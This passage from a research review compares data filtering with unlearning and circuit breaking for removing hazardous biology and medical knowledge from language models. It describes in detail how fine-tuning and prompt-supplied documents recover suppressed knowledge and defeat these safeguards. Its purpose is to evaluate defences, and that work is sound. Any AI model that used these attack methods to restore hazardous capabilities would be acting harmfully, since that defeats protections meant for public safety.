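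In *BLUR*, an unlearning benchmark, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on texts that varied in how closely they were related to the forgotten material but did not include the answers. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's answer it reproduced. On the WMDP questions, a model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0.12 before fine-tuning. It scored 0.31 after fine-tuning on closely related text, 0.17 after general college biology, and 0.15 after Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text.

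Lorem ipsum teaches no biology, so that last gain isn't new knowledge, but it could reflect restored fluency rather than recovered knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the model was producing near-gibberish. Its answers had a perplexity of 229 under the original model, compared with 1.5 for the original's own answers. Any two fluent answers to a question share some words, so fine-tuning that only restored ordinary sentences would increase the overlap. Hu and colleagues call a model retrained without the forgotten data the gold standard for comparison, but they consider retraining usually impractical and did not use such a model here.

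Hu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning an unlearned model on more relevant text recovers more of the unlearned knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in how the texts were compared. Hu and colleagues had made one pass over each collection of attack text, and the collections differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon's group gave every collection the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared.

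They then tested wording separately from topic. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and checked whether it would still give those ten authors' full names. One attack used other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another used questions about different authors in the test's wording, "What is the full name of the author born in …?"

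Fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions restored the names far more effectively. In a model given 50 steps of gradient ascent, it brought names back within a few updates, while fine-tuning on the questions about the right authors restored none, even though the published examples of those questions contain the authors' names. Yoon and colleagues attribute the difference to unlearning, which they believe suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names.

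Practice with the test format does not fully explain the result, because Yoon and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact full name, which a model could hardly guess from questions about other people. The model still knew the names, and the wording of the attack determined whether it produced them. An experimenter who had tried only the topical questions would have wrongly concluded that unlearning had removed them.

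A fine-tuning attack in the same format as the test is most likely to recover hidden knowledge, but it also gives a model that lacks the knowledge the most practice with the test. Practice alone can raise multiple-choice scores, so experimenters need a comparison to tell recovered knowledge from the effect of practice.

### Controls for a relearning test

The comparison should be with a model trained without the data and put through the same attack, because that model's score gives *g*. In studies of filtering, the filtered model can serve as this baseline, although its training data will still contain some material on the removed subject.

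The two models should also have similar scores before the attack. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the RMU model began with a far higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so its step count reflects both the repair of scrambled predictions and any medical knowledge it learned or recovered.

Finally, the attack text should not contain the tested facts or let the model infer them. The table compares the main experiments on these points. A dash means the experimenters had no ignorant model whose starting score they could match.

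| Experiment | Ignorant model under the same attack | Similar starting scores | Tested facts absent from attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger, facts from pretraining | No | — | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | No | — | Yes |
| Yoon and colleagues, similarly worded questions | No | — | Yes |
| Rathi and Radford, medicine | Yes | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | Yes | Yes | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology papers | Yes | Roughly | No |
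| O'Brien and colleagues, WikiText | Yes | Roughly | Nearly |

Lee and colleagues matched the starting points most closely, since their two students gave almost identical outputs before the attack. The attack taught Korean to both students, so the evidence for leftover knowledge is that one learned it faster than the other.

The WikiText experiment comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It supports the fairly narrow claim that circuit breaking left biology knowledge in one 6.9-billion-parameter model, while filtering left little that the experiment could recover.

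Nobody appears to have run the held-out-fact test on filtered and unlearned versions of the same pretrained model. Rosati and colleagues have supplied two of the three scores needed, and the missing one is for a circuit-broken model after the same attack. A score near the baseline's 60% would indicate that circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge without removing it, while a score near 45% would look much like a filtered model's. The standard error of the difference between two models on their test is about 7 points, so a convincing version would need several hundred questions with the near-duplicates removed. The models are public and the attack is short, so the experiment would take little compute.

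## Why knowledge never learned takes longer to restore

In experiments on knowledge and skills so far, attackers have needed more fine-tuning to undo filtering than to undo unlearning, but the margin varies widely. Each ratio in the table below is the amount of fine-tuning needed to undo filtering divided by the amount needed to undo the unlearning method. A dash marks a figure that the paper does not report.

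| Experiment | Parameters | Forget domain | Unlearning method | Endpoint | Cost to undo filtering | Cost to undo unlearning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, documents | 6.9 billion | Biology | Circuit breaking | Fixed, 10,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Dozens to several hundred steps | Over 10 |
| Rathi and Radford, documents | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Parity | — | — | 1.5 |
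| The same, loss masking | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Parity | — | — | 3 |
| The same, token removal | 1.8 billion | Medicine | RMU | Parity | — | — | 13 |
| *Beyond Data Filtering*, weak filter | 254 million | Biology | RMU | Parity | 85 million tokens | 13 million tokens | 6.5 |
| The same, strict filter | 254 million | Biology | RMU | Parity | 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens | 7 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, documents | 1.03 billion | Medicine | None on its own | Parity | 100,000 tokens | — | — |
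| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Four subjects | MaxEnt | Fixed, up to 200 passes | Little recovered | Most recovered | — |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | Korean | MaxEnt | Fixed, 500 steps | Slow relearning | Fast relearning | — |

### Why document filtering's lead varies

For document filtering, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to over 10, partly because the measurements use different endpoints. The figure of over 10 was measured after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, while the others compare how much fine-tuning was needed to relearn the knowledge.

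Leakage through the filter also matters. The three medical ratios are the best evidence because they share a model size, an unlearning method and an endpoint. Document filtering left medical sentences in articles about other topics. Token removal blanked out most of those sentences, and the ratio rose from 1.5 to 13.

Medicine is also a broad subject that ordinary web pages mention often. O'Brien and colleagues targeted a much narrower subject and filtered broadly around it, so the model learns less related knowledge that an attacker could build on through fine-tuning.

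*Beyond Data Filtering* and the medical experiment both used RMU for unlearning, yet document filtering's lead was 6.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. The test text is a more likely reason for this difference than the unlearning method, since learning the style of journal articles could close part of the gap for the medical models but not for the Wikipedia ones.

Better attacks could raise or lower the ratios. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio questions defeated every unlearning method it tested, once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. If unlearned models can be broken faster than the published runs suggest, filtering's advantage is larger than the ratios show. But a wider search over learning rates might also speed up attacks on filtered models, which would reduce that advantage.

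Model size does not explain the spread, since the ratio is 6.5 at 254 million parameters, 1.5 at 1.8 billion and over 10 at 6.9 billion. Within the medical experiment, however, where size was the main thing that changed, filtering's lead over RMU grew with size.

### A wrapper over intact abilities

The most common explanation for filtering's lead is that training after pretraining leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a small correction. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called this correction a wrapper in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. If pretraining taught the model a function *f*, the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is simple. Undoing the fine-tuning then only requires removing *g*.

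They tested this on small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had compiled short programs into the weights. One model counted how often a certain letter appeared in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the new letter always appeared *q* more times than the old one, so the model could answer every training example correctly by counting the old letter and adding *q*, without learning to count the new one.

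Jain and colleagues also trained models from scratch on artificial languages and on simple children's stories. Across these set-ups, the wrapper was often in just a few weights or neurons, and deleting them brought the old ability back. A linear probe could read the old answers from the model's activations even when the model no longer output them. Further fine-tuning on some of the pretraining data restored the old ability within a few steps.

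This result comes from ordinary fine-tuning tasks, with learning rates well below those of pretraining. It may not hold for unlearning methods, which are designed to destroy an ability and might change the model more deeply.

O'Brien and colleagues open *Deep Ignorance* by quoting the wrapper account, and the circuit breaking they tested is close to a wrapper by design. They trained it as low-rank adapters in six layers and left the rest of the network unchanged. A second low-rank change that cancelled the first would therefore restore the original model exactly. Fine-tuning need not find that exact change, but the attacker knows that a small one exists. Nobody knows of a comparably small change that would give a filtered model the missing biology.

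Unlearning methods without adapters also seem to leave knowledge in place in larger models. Yang and colleagues, whose neuron measurements suggested that unlearning mostly adds opposition to a fact, also fine-tuned their unlearned models on 1,000 general instruction-following examples. Accuracy on the targeted facts rose from zero to between 14% and 33% in Llama models unlearned by existing methods. In a Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent, it reached 64%, compared with 79% before unlearning. That model had also lost about half its accuracy on facts it was meant to keep, so some of the gain may come from a general repair of the model.

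However, the same unlearning procedure can either hide a single phrasing or suppress the behaviour behind it, depending on the model's earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three responses to unsafe requests, in six different orders: a refusal and two differently worded ways of complying. They then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. That wording became less likely after all six orders, but the other compliant wording became less likely after only two.

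### How far the weights moved, and where

A related explanation is that unlearning hardly changes the weights, so an attacker only has to move them a short distance to restore the knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argued that moving the weights farther from the original makes unlearned models more robust. This distance is ‖*θ*ᵤ − *θ*₀‖, the square root of the summed squared changes, where *θ*₀ is the original weights and *θ*ᵤ is the unlearned ones.

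Chen and colleagues found that how far unlearning moves a model's weights predicts little about how much forgotten text attacks can recover. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU moved the weights by 0.77 and negative preference optimisation by 0.75. Averaged over three attacks, the score for reproducing forgotten text rose by 0.42 after RMU and by 0.12 after negative preference optimisation. An older pruning method moved the weights by 121 and Chen's own method by 81, yet the score rose slightly more after the older method.

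They then ranked 30 unlearned models by how far each had moved and how much forgotten text it recovered. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that models that moved farther always recovered less. It shrank to −0.10 when they left out their own method.

A measure of which weights had moved did much better, with a correlation of −0.78, or −0.74 without their own method. It is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for forget-domain text than for other text. The reason lies in how fine-tuning works. In a layer that computes **y** = *W***x**, the gradient for one weight is

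∂*L*/∂*W*ᵢⱼ = (∂*L*/∂*y*ᵢ) *x*ⱼ.

If the input *x*ⱼ is near zero on the attack text, the weight barely changes. Fine-tuning on unrelated text therefore can't repair weights that are active only on the forgotten subject. An attacker with text on that subject activates them again, and Chen and colleagues say their argument is weaker in that case. Their pruned version of the 1-billion-parameter model regained 0.03 after fine-tuning on unrelated text and 0.10 when the attacker added forgotten text.

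The same study's reference model, which never trained on the forgotten facts, gives further reason to doubt that distance is what matters. Its score rose by less than 0.01 on average, even though its weights are probably also close to the original model's. Chen and colleagues don't report its distance, but developers make such models by briefly fine-tuning the same Llama model on slightly different data.

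What does seem to matter is how many facts share the change. Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mainly changes the few directions along which activations vary most, also derived an approximate rule for the size of the shift:

expected squared shift along direction *k* ∝ *σₖ*²,

where *σₖ*² is the variance along that direction. High-variance directions are common to many texts on the subject. Almost any such text in an attack therefore pushes the activations back along them, which helps restore facts that the text never mentions. In a filtered model, no unlearning step has shifted the activations, so there is no such shift to reverse.

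### Facts the attacker has to supply

If a model never learned a set of unrelated facts, fine-tuning can teach it only those that the attack text states or implies. Suppose the subject contains *N* independent facts, each takes *ℓ* tokens to state, and the model must read each one *k* times to learn it. Then, roughly,

C(filtered) ≈ *Nkℓ*, while C(unlearned) ≈ *s*,

where *s* is the cost of reversing the shared change and doesn't depend on *N*. As an invented example, let *ℓ* be 50 tokens, *k* be 10 and *s* be 500,000 tokens. With 10,000 facts, the filtered model needs 5 million tokens, ten times as many as the unlearned one. With 1,000 facts, both need the same.

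If this account is right, filtering protects a large body of knowledge much better than a few isolated facts. An attacker who wants only one fact, and already has a text that states it, gains little from a model in which that fact was hidden rather than never learned. This may be another reason the ratios differ, since filtering should do better on tests that cover more independent facts. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the number of facts.

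The indirect evidence for this account is fairly good. As it predicts, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored biology knowledge in circuit-broken models but not in filtered ones. Rathi and Radford also used linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from other tokens, which worked almost as well in their filtered models as in the baseline. Separating neurology from infectious disease worked noticeably worse in the filtered models than in the baseline. The filtered models could recognise unfamiliar medical text without representing the distinctions within it. This is more consistent with missing knowledge than with hidden knowledge, although Rathi and Radford did not run the same probe on their RMU model.

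The timing of training may also make knowledge take longer to restore. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that fine-tuning a finished model on a subject may teach it less than including the same text in pretraining. If so, *k* is larger for an attacker than it was for the developer. None of the experiments in the table isolated this effect.

### What a filtered model can build on

The estimate *Nkℓ* assumes that facts are independent and that the model starts with no relevant knowledge. A filtered model usually knows a lot about related subjects, which can help it learn the missing facts much faster.

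Rosati and colleagues give an extreme case, a model with a single weight *a* that outputs *ax* for an input *x* of either 1 or −1. The correct output is *x*. At *a* = 0 the model always outputs zero, which carries no information about the correct output. The squared loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 sets *a* to 1 and makes every output correct. The model had no knowledge of the task, but its input was already in a form that made the task trivial.

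They also tested BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it on a task to 92% accuracy, then used unlearning to lower its accuracy to 53%, close to guessing. The table shows how many fine-tuning steps each version needed to recover or learn the task.

| Version of the model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Taught the task, then unlearned | 252 |
| Pretrained, never taught the task | 75 |
| Random weights | Over 1,000 |

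Pretraining on other text made the task at least thirteen times faster to learn. The model that had never been taught the task also learned it more than three times as fast as the unlearned model, the reverse of the pattern in the large experiments. The task was probably simple enough that there was little to memorise, so *N* was small and never having been taught the task gave little protection. Unlearning may also have damaged the model in ways that took time to repair. The comparison is imperfect because the model that was never taught the task did worse than the unlearned one on what both were meant to keep.

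Step counts also depend on the form in which a model's weights are stored. Rewriting one of the unlearned BERT models in an equivalent form, which left its outputs unchanged, cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. A model can also relearn slowly even when its knowledge is intact. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* tests a defence that slows fine-tuning, and the defence worked about equally well on a Llama model whether or not the model had first been through unlearning. The same problem arises for the biology result, because Rosati and colleagues' attack on the released *Deep Ignorance* models narrowed filtering's lead by rewriting the weights.

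The Wikipedia experiment suggests that knowledge of neighbouring subjects doesn't always speed up relearning much. The strict filter removed those subjects as well as biology, but their removal lengthened relearning by only one measurement interval. The models were small, though, and larger ones may make better use of related knowledge.

Related text that passes the filter can also contain the forbidden knowledge. Fine-tuning then partly restores latent knowledge the model learned from that text, and the filtered model starts to behave like a model that has undergone unlearning.

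### Predictions for a much larger model

The explanations have different amounts of support, and they disagree about what would happen in a model of, say, 70 billion parameters.

| Explanation | Evidence | Prediction for a much larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training adds a thin wrapper | Tested in small models, with indirect support at 3 to 7 billion parameters | Undoing unlearning takes a shrinking share of pretraining compute |
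| Unlearning shifts directions that many facts share | Measured at 8 billion parameters, with a theory that assumes small changes | One short attack restores more facts, because the model knew more |
| Unlearned weights stay close to the original | Tested at 1 and 3 billion parameters, with weak support | Pushing the weights farther adds little protection by itself |
| The attack text must supply each missing fact | Indirect support only | Undoing filtering takes more text, because the baseline knows more facts |
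| Related knowledge speeds relearning | Tested in one tiny model, otherwise conjecture | Each missing fact takes less text to teach |
| Leaks leave latent knowledge | Tested up to 1.8 billion parameters | Filtering loses its lead unless filters improve |

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtering and RMU widens with model size, which agrees with the wrapper account, but they tested no models above 1.8 billion parameters. Two of the other effects may roughly cancel out, since larger baselines may know more facts while larger filtered models may learn each one faster. That would explain why the amount of text needed to undo document filtering hardly changed with size in Glarou and Jaggi's models, though some of that text may have taught style rather than facts.

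Leakage is the most worrying of the six, because larger models usually train on more text. If 0.1% of a corpus concerns the forbidden subject and the filter catches 98% of that, about 11 million relevant tokens get through in a corpus of 550 billion tokens, and about 300 million in one of 15 trillion. The larger figure matches the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their entire attack. The leaked tokens would be scattered through other text instead of concentrated in one run, so the model might learn less from them.

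*Beyond Data Filtering* also cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of malicious samples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same were true of scientific knowledge, a filter with a fixed error rate would protect models less as they grow. But planting a behaviour with text written for that purpose may be much easier than teaching a science through stray documents.

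A developer could test several of these predictions without using any hazardous text. It could add known numbers of invented facts to a pretraining corpus, let a known share of them through the filter, and measure the tokens needed for parity at several model sizes. Comparing those token counts with the number needed to undo unlearning in models trained on all the facts would show whether filtering's advantage depends most on the number of missing facts, the share that gets through the filter, or model size.

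## The stage of training at which data is left out

The filtered models described so far were trained on filtered data from start to finish. A developer might prefer to filter only one stage of training, for example if someone discovers after pretraining that a subject is dangerous. If filtering the annealing data were enough, the developer could return to the checkpoint saved just before annealing and repeat only that stage. For the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, annealing took 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, or about 1,400 of the 15,632 GPU-hours.

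Filtering less of the corpus would also preserve more useful text. The compute that filtering requires matters less, since even the most compute-intensive version added only 0.83% to training compute.

### Why annealing may count for more

A document seen during annealing may affect the final model more than one seen early in pretraining, because little training follows to overwrite what the model learned from it. Specialised text is also more concentrated in annealing data, as it was in the biology experiment.

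The most selective filter that O'Brien and colleagues built removed 0.94% of the documents in pretraining and 2.02% in annealing, which suggests that relevant documents were about twice as common in annealing. If the removed documents were of average length, pretraining held about 4.7 billion relevant tokens and annealing about 1 billion, so more than four-fifths of the relevant text was in pretraining.

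The learning rate also affects how much a document changes the weights. In these models, the rate fell to 0.000012 by the end of pretraining, returned to 0.0003 early in annealing, and then fell to zero. A document used early in annealing could therefore change the weights up to 25 times as much as one used at the end of pretraining, while a document used in the last few steps of annealing barely changed them.

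### Four combinations of filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model for each combination of their strict and lenient filters in the two training stages. The lenient filter uses a classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter removes. The biology column below is the average of the robust multiple-choice and cloze scores.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Biology | MMLU |
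|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.66% | 44.92% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.90% | 43.21% |
| Strict | Lenient | 30.38% | 44.82% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 30.50% | 43.91% |
| Lenient | Strict | 30.97% | 43.16% |

All four filtered models scored about 9 or 10 points below the baseline in biology. They differed by at most 1.1 points, which is roughly one standard error, so their ranking means little. On average, the strict filter lowered the biology score by 0.6 points when used in pretraining and made no difference when used in annealing.

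The two models with strict annealing filters scored 1.2 points lower on MMLU, on average, than the two with lenient ones. The strict filter may have caused this, because many of the harmless documents it removes from annealing are scientific, and O'Brien and colleagues replaced some of what the lenient filter removed with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. But they trained only one model per combination of filters, so the difference could also come from chance variation between runs.

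The grid cannot show whether filtering one stage would be enough, because every filtered model in it used filters in both stages, and even the lenient filter is designed to remove most of the relevant text. A model filtered only in annealing might score anywhere from about 30% to about the baseline's 40%. The scores were also measured before any fine-tuning attack, so they don't show how long each model would resist one.

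### The two missing runs

None of the 18 models that O'Brien and colleagues released went through both pretraining and annealing with filtering in only one of the two stages, and nobody appears to have published such a model since. However, the release includes the training data and four models saved just before annealing, one of them unfiltered, so other researchers could produce the missing models without repeating pretraining.

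One run would anneal the unfiltered model on filtered data. If the resulting model resisted the 10,000-step attack as well as a fully filtered model does, a developer could protect an existing model by repeating its last stage on filtered data. The other run would anneal a filtered model on unfiltered data to measure how much protection is lost when only that stage is unfiltered. At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, each run would cost about $4,300, plus about $100 for each attack.

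These runs would help a developer decide where to filter, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model exposed during pretraining would have seen over four times as many relevant tokens as the one exposed during annealing. Until someone runs these experiments, filtering both stages is the safer choice.

### How facts fade during later training

Studies of how models learn and lose facts offer some indirect evidence about early exposure. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining the open model OLMo-7B from copies saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They added passages of invented facts, such as the history of a government on Mars, to the training data. In two versions of the experiment, the model was trained on each passage, or a paraphrase of it,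 ten times, 100 steps apart, and then only on ordinary text.

Each time the model saw a passage, it gave the invented facts a higher probability, which then sank again over the following steps. Let *R*(*t*) be the share of the total gain in log-probability that remains *t* steps after the last peak. Chang and colleagues found that

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁),

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as it does between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For direct recall of paraphrased passages, *a* was about 0.2 in all three copies. Reading the logarithm as base ten, which fits the gains still visible about 1,100 steps after the last passage, the model loses a fifth of its original gain with every tenfold increase in time.

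We can apply this rate to the training schedule of the biology models, which used the same number of sequences per batch. About 71,500 steps follow a document in the middle of pretraining, 12 times the 6,000 that follow one in the middle of annealing. The model would therefore lose about 22 percentage points more of its initial gain from the earlier document (0.2 × log₁₀ 12 ≈ 0.22), which is noticeable but far from complete erasure. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the number of steps over which it was measured.

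Whether a model loses early knowledge of a subject depends on whether the later training text leaves that subject out. Chang and colleagues propose that a model can accumulate knowledge of a fact if the fact appears again before the model loses what it gained from the previous exposure. A few documents that get past a filter could therefore preserve early knowledge, even if the model would learn little from them alone.

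In the earliest copy, facts also lasted longer when they were paraphrased than when they were repeated exactly (*a* was 0.20 for paraphrases and 0.26 for exact repeats). Training data on a scientific subject is closer to paraphrase, because many papers describe the same findings differently. The ability to combine facts from several sentences grew more slowly than recall but also tended to fade more slowly.

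Later copies of the model learned no more from each passage than earlier ones. The latest copy forgot exactly repeated passages more slowly, but this advantage disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all three copies at the same learning rate. The lower learning rate late in pretraining had slowed the forgetting. Annealing ends with the learning rate near zero, so its last steps should erase little of what the model learned earlier in that stage.

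Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that models become worse at acquiring and retaining new knowledge as pretraining proceeds. They measured knowledge entropy, which is high when a model draws on many of its internal memory sources and low when it relies on a few. It fell steadily during pretraining as these abilities declined. Making inactive sources more active improved both abilities, which suggests that the link is more than a coincidence.

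The two studies disagree about whether learning gets harder as pretraining goes on, but neither suggests that a model learns more from a document because it comes late. If each token matters more during annealing, the likelier reasons are that the text is concentrated, the learning rate has been refreshed and little training follows. The decline in learning that Kim and colleagues describe would also help a developer who filters, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing facts after pretraining.

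### Whether faded knowledge is gone

A fact can become improbable in a model's output and still be easy to restore, as many unlearned models show. Rosati and colleagues examine this possibility with a model that has a single weight *θ*, which is also its output. The weight starts at zero. The model trains on one target example, whose correct value *Y* is either 1 or −1, and on *T* − 1 safe examples whose correct value is 0. With a learning rate of *η* and the target example at position *i*, counting from zero, training ends with

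*θ* = *η*(1 − *η*)^(*T* − *i* − 1) *Y*.

With *η* = 0.1 and *T* = 100, the weight ends at ±0.1 if the target example comes last and at about ±0.000003 if it comes first. An attacker who then fine-tunes on the target example at the same learning rate needs 18 steps to reach a loss of 0.01 if the example came last, and 19 if it came first or the model never saw it.

The sign of the weight still reveals *Y* exactly, even after early exposure, so all the information about the example survives, but it doesn't give the attacker a useful head start. In this tiny model, an attacker could read the sign and enlarge the weight, but finding a comparable trace among billions of weights would be much harder. A large model could also retain useful structure that a single weight can't hold.

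Rosati and colleagues then tested the order of training on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. They kept the amount of data for a target task fixed and varied when it appeared among the other training data. The target task was either sorting news stories by topic or generating text from structured data. Recovery tended to be faster the later the target data appeared.

This is the most direct evidence that early exposure followed by other training leaves a model harder to restore than late exposure does. But the tasks were ordinary skills that require few new facts, and the model was about a fortieth the size of the biology models. A trend from early to late exposure also doesn't show that the earliest exposure is as safe as no exposure.

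Glarou and Jaggi varied the timing of a different intervention. They filtered medical documents out of ordinary pretraining but occasionally used some of them in a suppression step, which trained the model to predict medical text badly. They began these steps at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, using the same number each time. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to reach the unfiltered baseline's loss on medical articles, as a multiple of what filtering alone required.

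| Parameters | From the start | After 20% | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | — | 16.01 |

Starting suppression after 60% of training gave the most resistance at every model size. Later starts meant that the suppression steps were closer together, but Glarou and Jaggi found that using this spacing from the beginning did not produce the same resistance. At 521 million parameters, starting early preserved about 85% of the resistance and harmed biology less. They suggest that a model must develop separate representations of medicine and related subjects before training can suppress one without harming the other.

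These results are consistent with recent training having more influence on the final weights. They provide little evidence about how long the effects of ordinary exposure to data last, because the suppression steps used medical documents to make the model worse at medicine.

### Timing and refusals

The largest study of timing, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), concerns behaviour. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only text rated safe until they added the kinds of material that Maini and colleagues had used: rewritten harmful text, refusals and, in some models, tags marking unsafe text. They introduced this material at the start, after 20% of pretraining or after 60%. They trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering.

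Under ordinary text generation, the models that received the additions after 20% or 60% of training were the least likely to continue harmful prompts, and the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to. After all the models had been trained to follow instructions and then on harmless maths problems, starting the additions after about 20% of training gave the best results. Starting them immediately was better when the developer used the tags to discard risky continuations during generation.

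These models differed in how much safety text they saw as well as when they saw it. A model that started seeing the additions after 60% of training had half as much training with them as one that started after 20%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. But timing and quantity could still have had opposite effects, which this design cannot separate.

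The study's nearest measure of factual knowledge was a trivia test. Models that received the additions from the start scored 12.7%, those that received them after 20% of training scored 10.0%, and those that received them after 60% scored 5.8%. The model that never received them scored 6.0%. If late text had a particularly strong effect on knowledge, the models that received the additions after 60% should probably have outscored the model that never did. But the trivia questions weren't designed to cover the added text, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

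Sam and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could restore knowledge of a subject left out of the training data. They also did not train any model on untreated harmful text early and then stop using that text. Their results therefore help a developer decide when to teach refusals, but not when to leave out hazardous knowledge.

### A test with equal exposure

A direct test would place the same number of forget-domain tokens at different points in otherwise identical training runs. The tokens could come from passages about an invented science with thousands of facts that appear nowhere else in the training data. Since forgetting seems to follow the logarithm of time, it would make sense to place the passages at the start of one run, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 steps from the end of three others, and leave them out of a fifth.

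The learning rate would need to stay constant from the first exposure to the end of training. Otherwise the late passages would also change the weights least, and the effect of position couldn't be separated from the effect of step size. A second set of runs with a normal schedule could show what happens in practice. Training five 1.8-billion-parameter models on 36 billion tokens each, with three repeats per model, would take roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, or about $12,000, for each schedule.

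The experimenter would then attack each model by fine-tuning it on the same text, which states the invented facts, and would tune the learning rate separately for each model. The experimenter would count the tokens each model needs to match the score that the most recently exposed model had before the attack. If the model exposed at the start of training needed as many tokens as the one that never saw the passages, a developer of a similar model could tolerate some early exposure. If the model exposed at the start needed far fewer, later training would have hidden the facts without removing them.

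Comparing the early-exposed model with the never-exposed model on a held-out-fact test like Deeb and Roger's could also reveal latent knowledge in the early-exposed model, even if both had scored the same before the attack.

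## Combining filtering with safeguards added after training

Filtering every stage of training can keep a subject out of a model's weights, but it has no effect on what a user puts in the prompt. A user can paste in a document on the missing subject, or connect the model to a search tool that fetches one, and then ask questions about it. A developer can also apply circuit breaking, unlearning or refusal training to a filtered model, which might stop it from answering these questions.

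### Reading a fact instead of remembering it

O'Brien and colleagues measured the gap with multiple-choice questions. They had a language model write one from each of 1,000 abstracts in their collection of biology papers. Experts were meant to know the answers without help, while non-experts were meant to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The closed-book prompt contained only the question, while the open-book prompt also contained the abstract, as if a search tool had returned exactly the right text and nothing else.

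The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version but nearly matched the unfiltered baseline on the open-book version. In their companion article, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because models perform best when they combine stored knowledge with what they read. This is plausible because the question writers were told to write questions that take solid background knowledge to answer. Some questions were probably harder than the researchers intended, even with the abstract.

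Filtering could hardly have prevented this, because a model learns to read from all of its training text, and removing the biology text leaves that skill intact. If a passage states which protein an enzyme cuts, a model can repeat the answer even if neither molecule appeared in its training data.

Circuit breaking does impair this ability. When O'Brien and colleagues applied it to filtered models, the models were less likely to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts the activations that forget-domain text produces, whether the text comes from the user or the model. The disruption presumably also affects legitimate users, such as a vaccine researcher who wants a paper summarised.

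It is less clear how much an attacker gains from a model that can answer questions about text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could use the tool directly, so the model may add little. Their test can't be used to measure this, because they aimed for questions a non-expert could answer from the abstract. A model might help more with combining findings from dozens of papers, although a filtered model might do worse at that because it lacks background knowledge.

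The same ability could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could connect a filtered model to a database on the subject removed from its training data, for trusted users only. Everyone else would use the same model without the database.

### What circuit breaking adds

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks on filtered models that also had circuit breaking, both with and without latent adversarial training. They present the results as charts, so the table describes them in words.

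| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, no attack | Low scores | Low scores | About the same |
| 16 example questions and answers in the prompt | Some resistance | More resistance | Strong resistance |
| Disturbance to the activations | Weak on multiple choice, stronger on cloze | Stronger on multiple choice, weaker on cloze | More resistance than filtering alone |
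| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Still below the baseline after 10,000 steps | Back to the baseline after a small amount | Slightly more resistance than filtering alone, at best |

Filtering was weaker than circuit breaking against few-shot prompts and, on multiple-choice questions, against disturbances to the activations. Adding circuit breaking to filtering reduced both weaknesses, and scores on the other tests stayed about the same.

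O'Brien and colleagues say only that the combination "might offer slight improvements" against fine-tuning. We would expect no more than that from the separate results. Circuit breaking alone withstood between a few dozen and several hundred steps, while filtering withstood all 10,000. If the two effects were additive, circuit breaking would extend the resistance by a few per cent, which would be hard to see in a chart that averages four varied runs.

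None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. Fine-tuning weakens circuit breaking, and filtering doesn't protect against supplied text, so neither safeguard makes up for the other's weakness against this attack. They describe such attacks as a likely weak point of the whole strategy.

### Training on false documents

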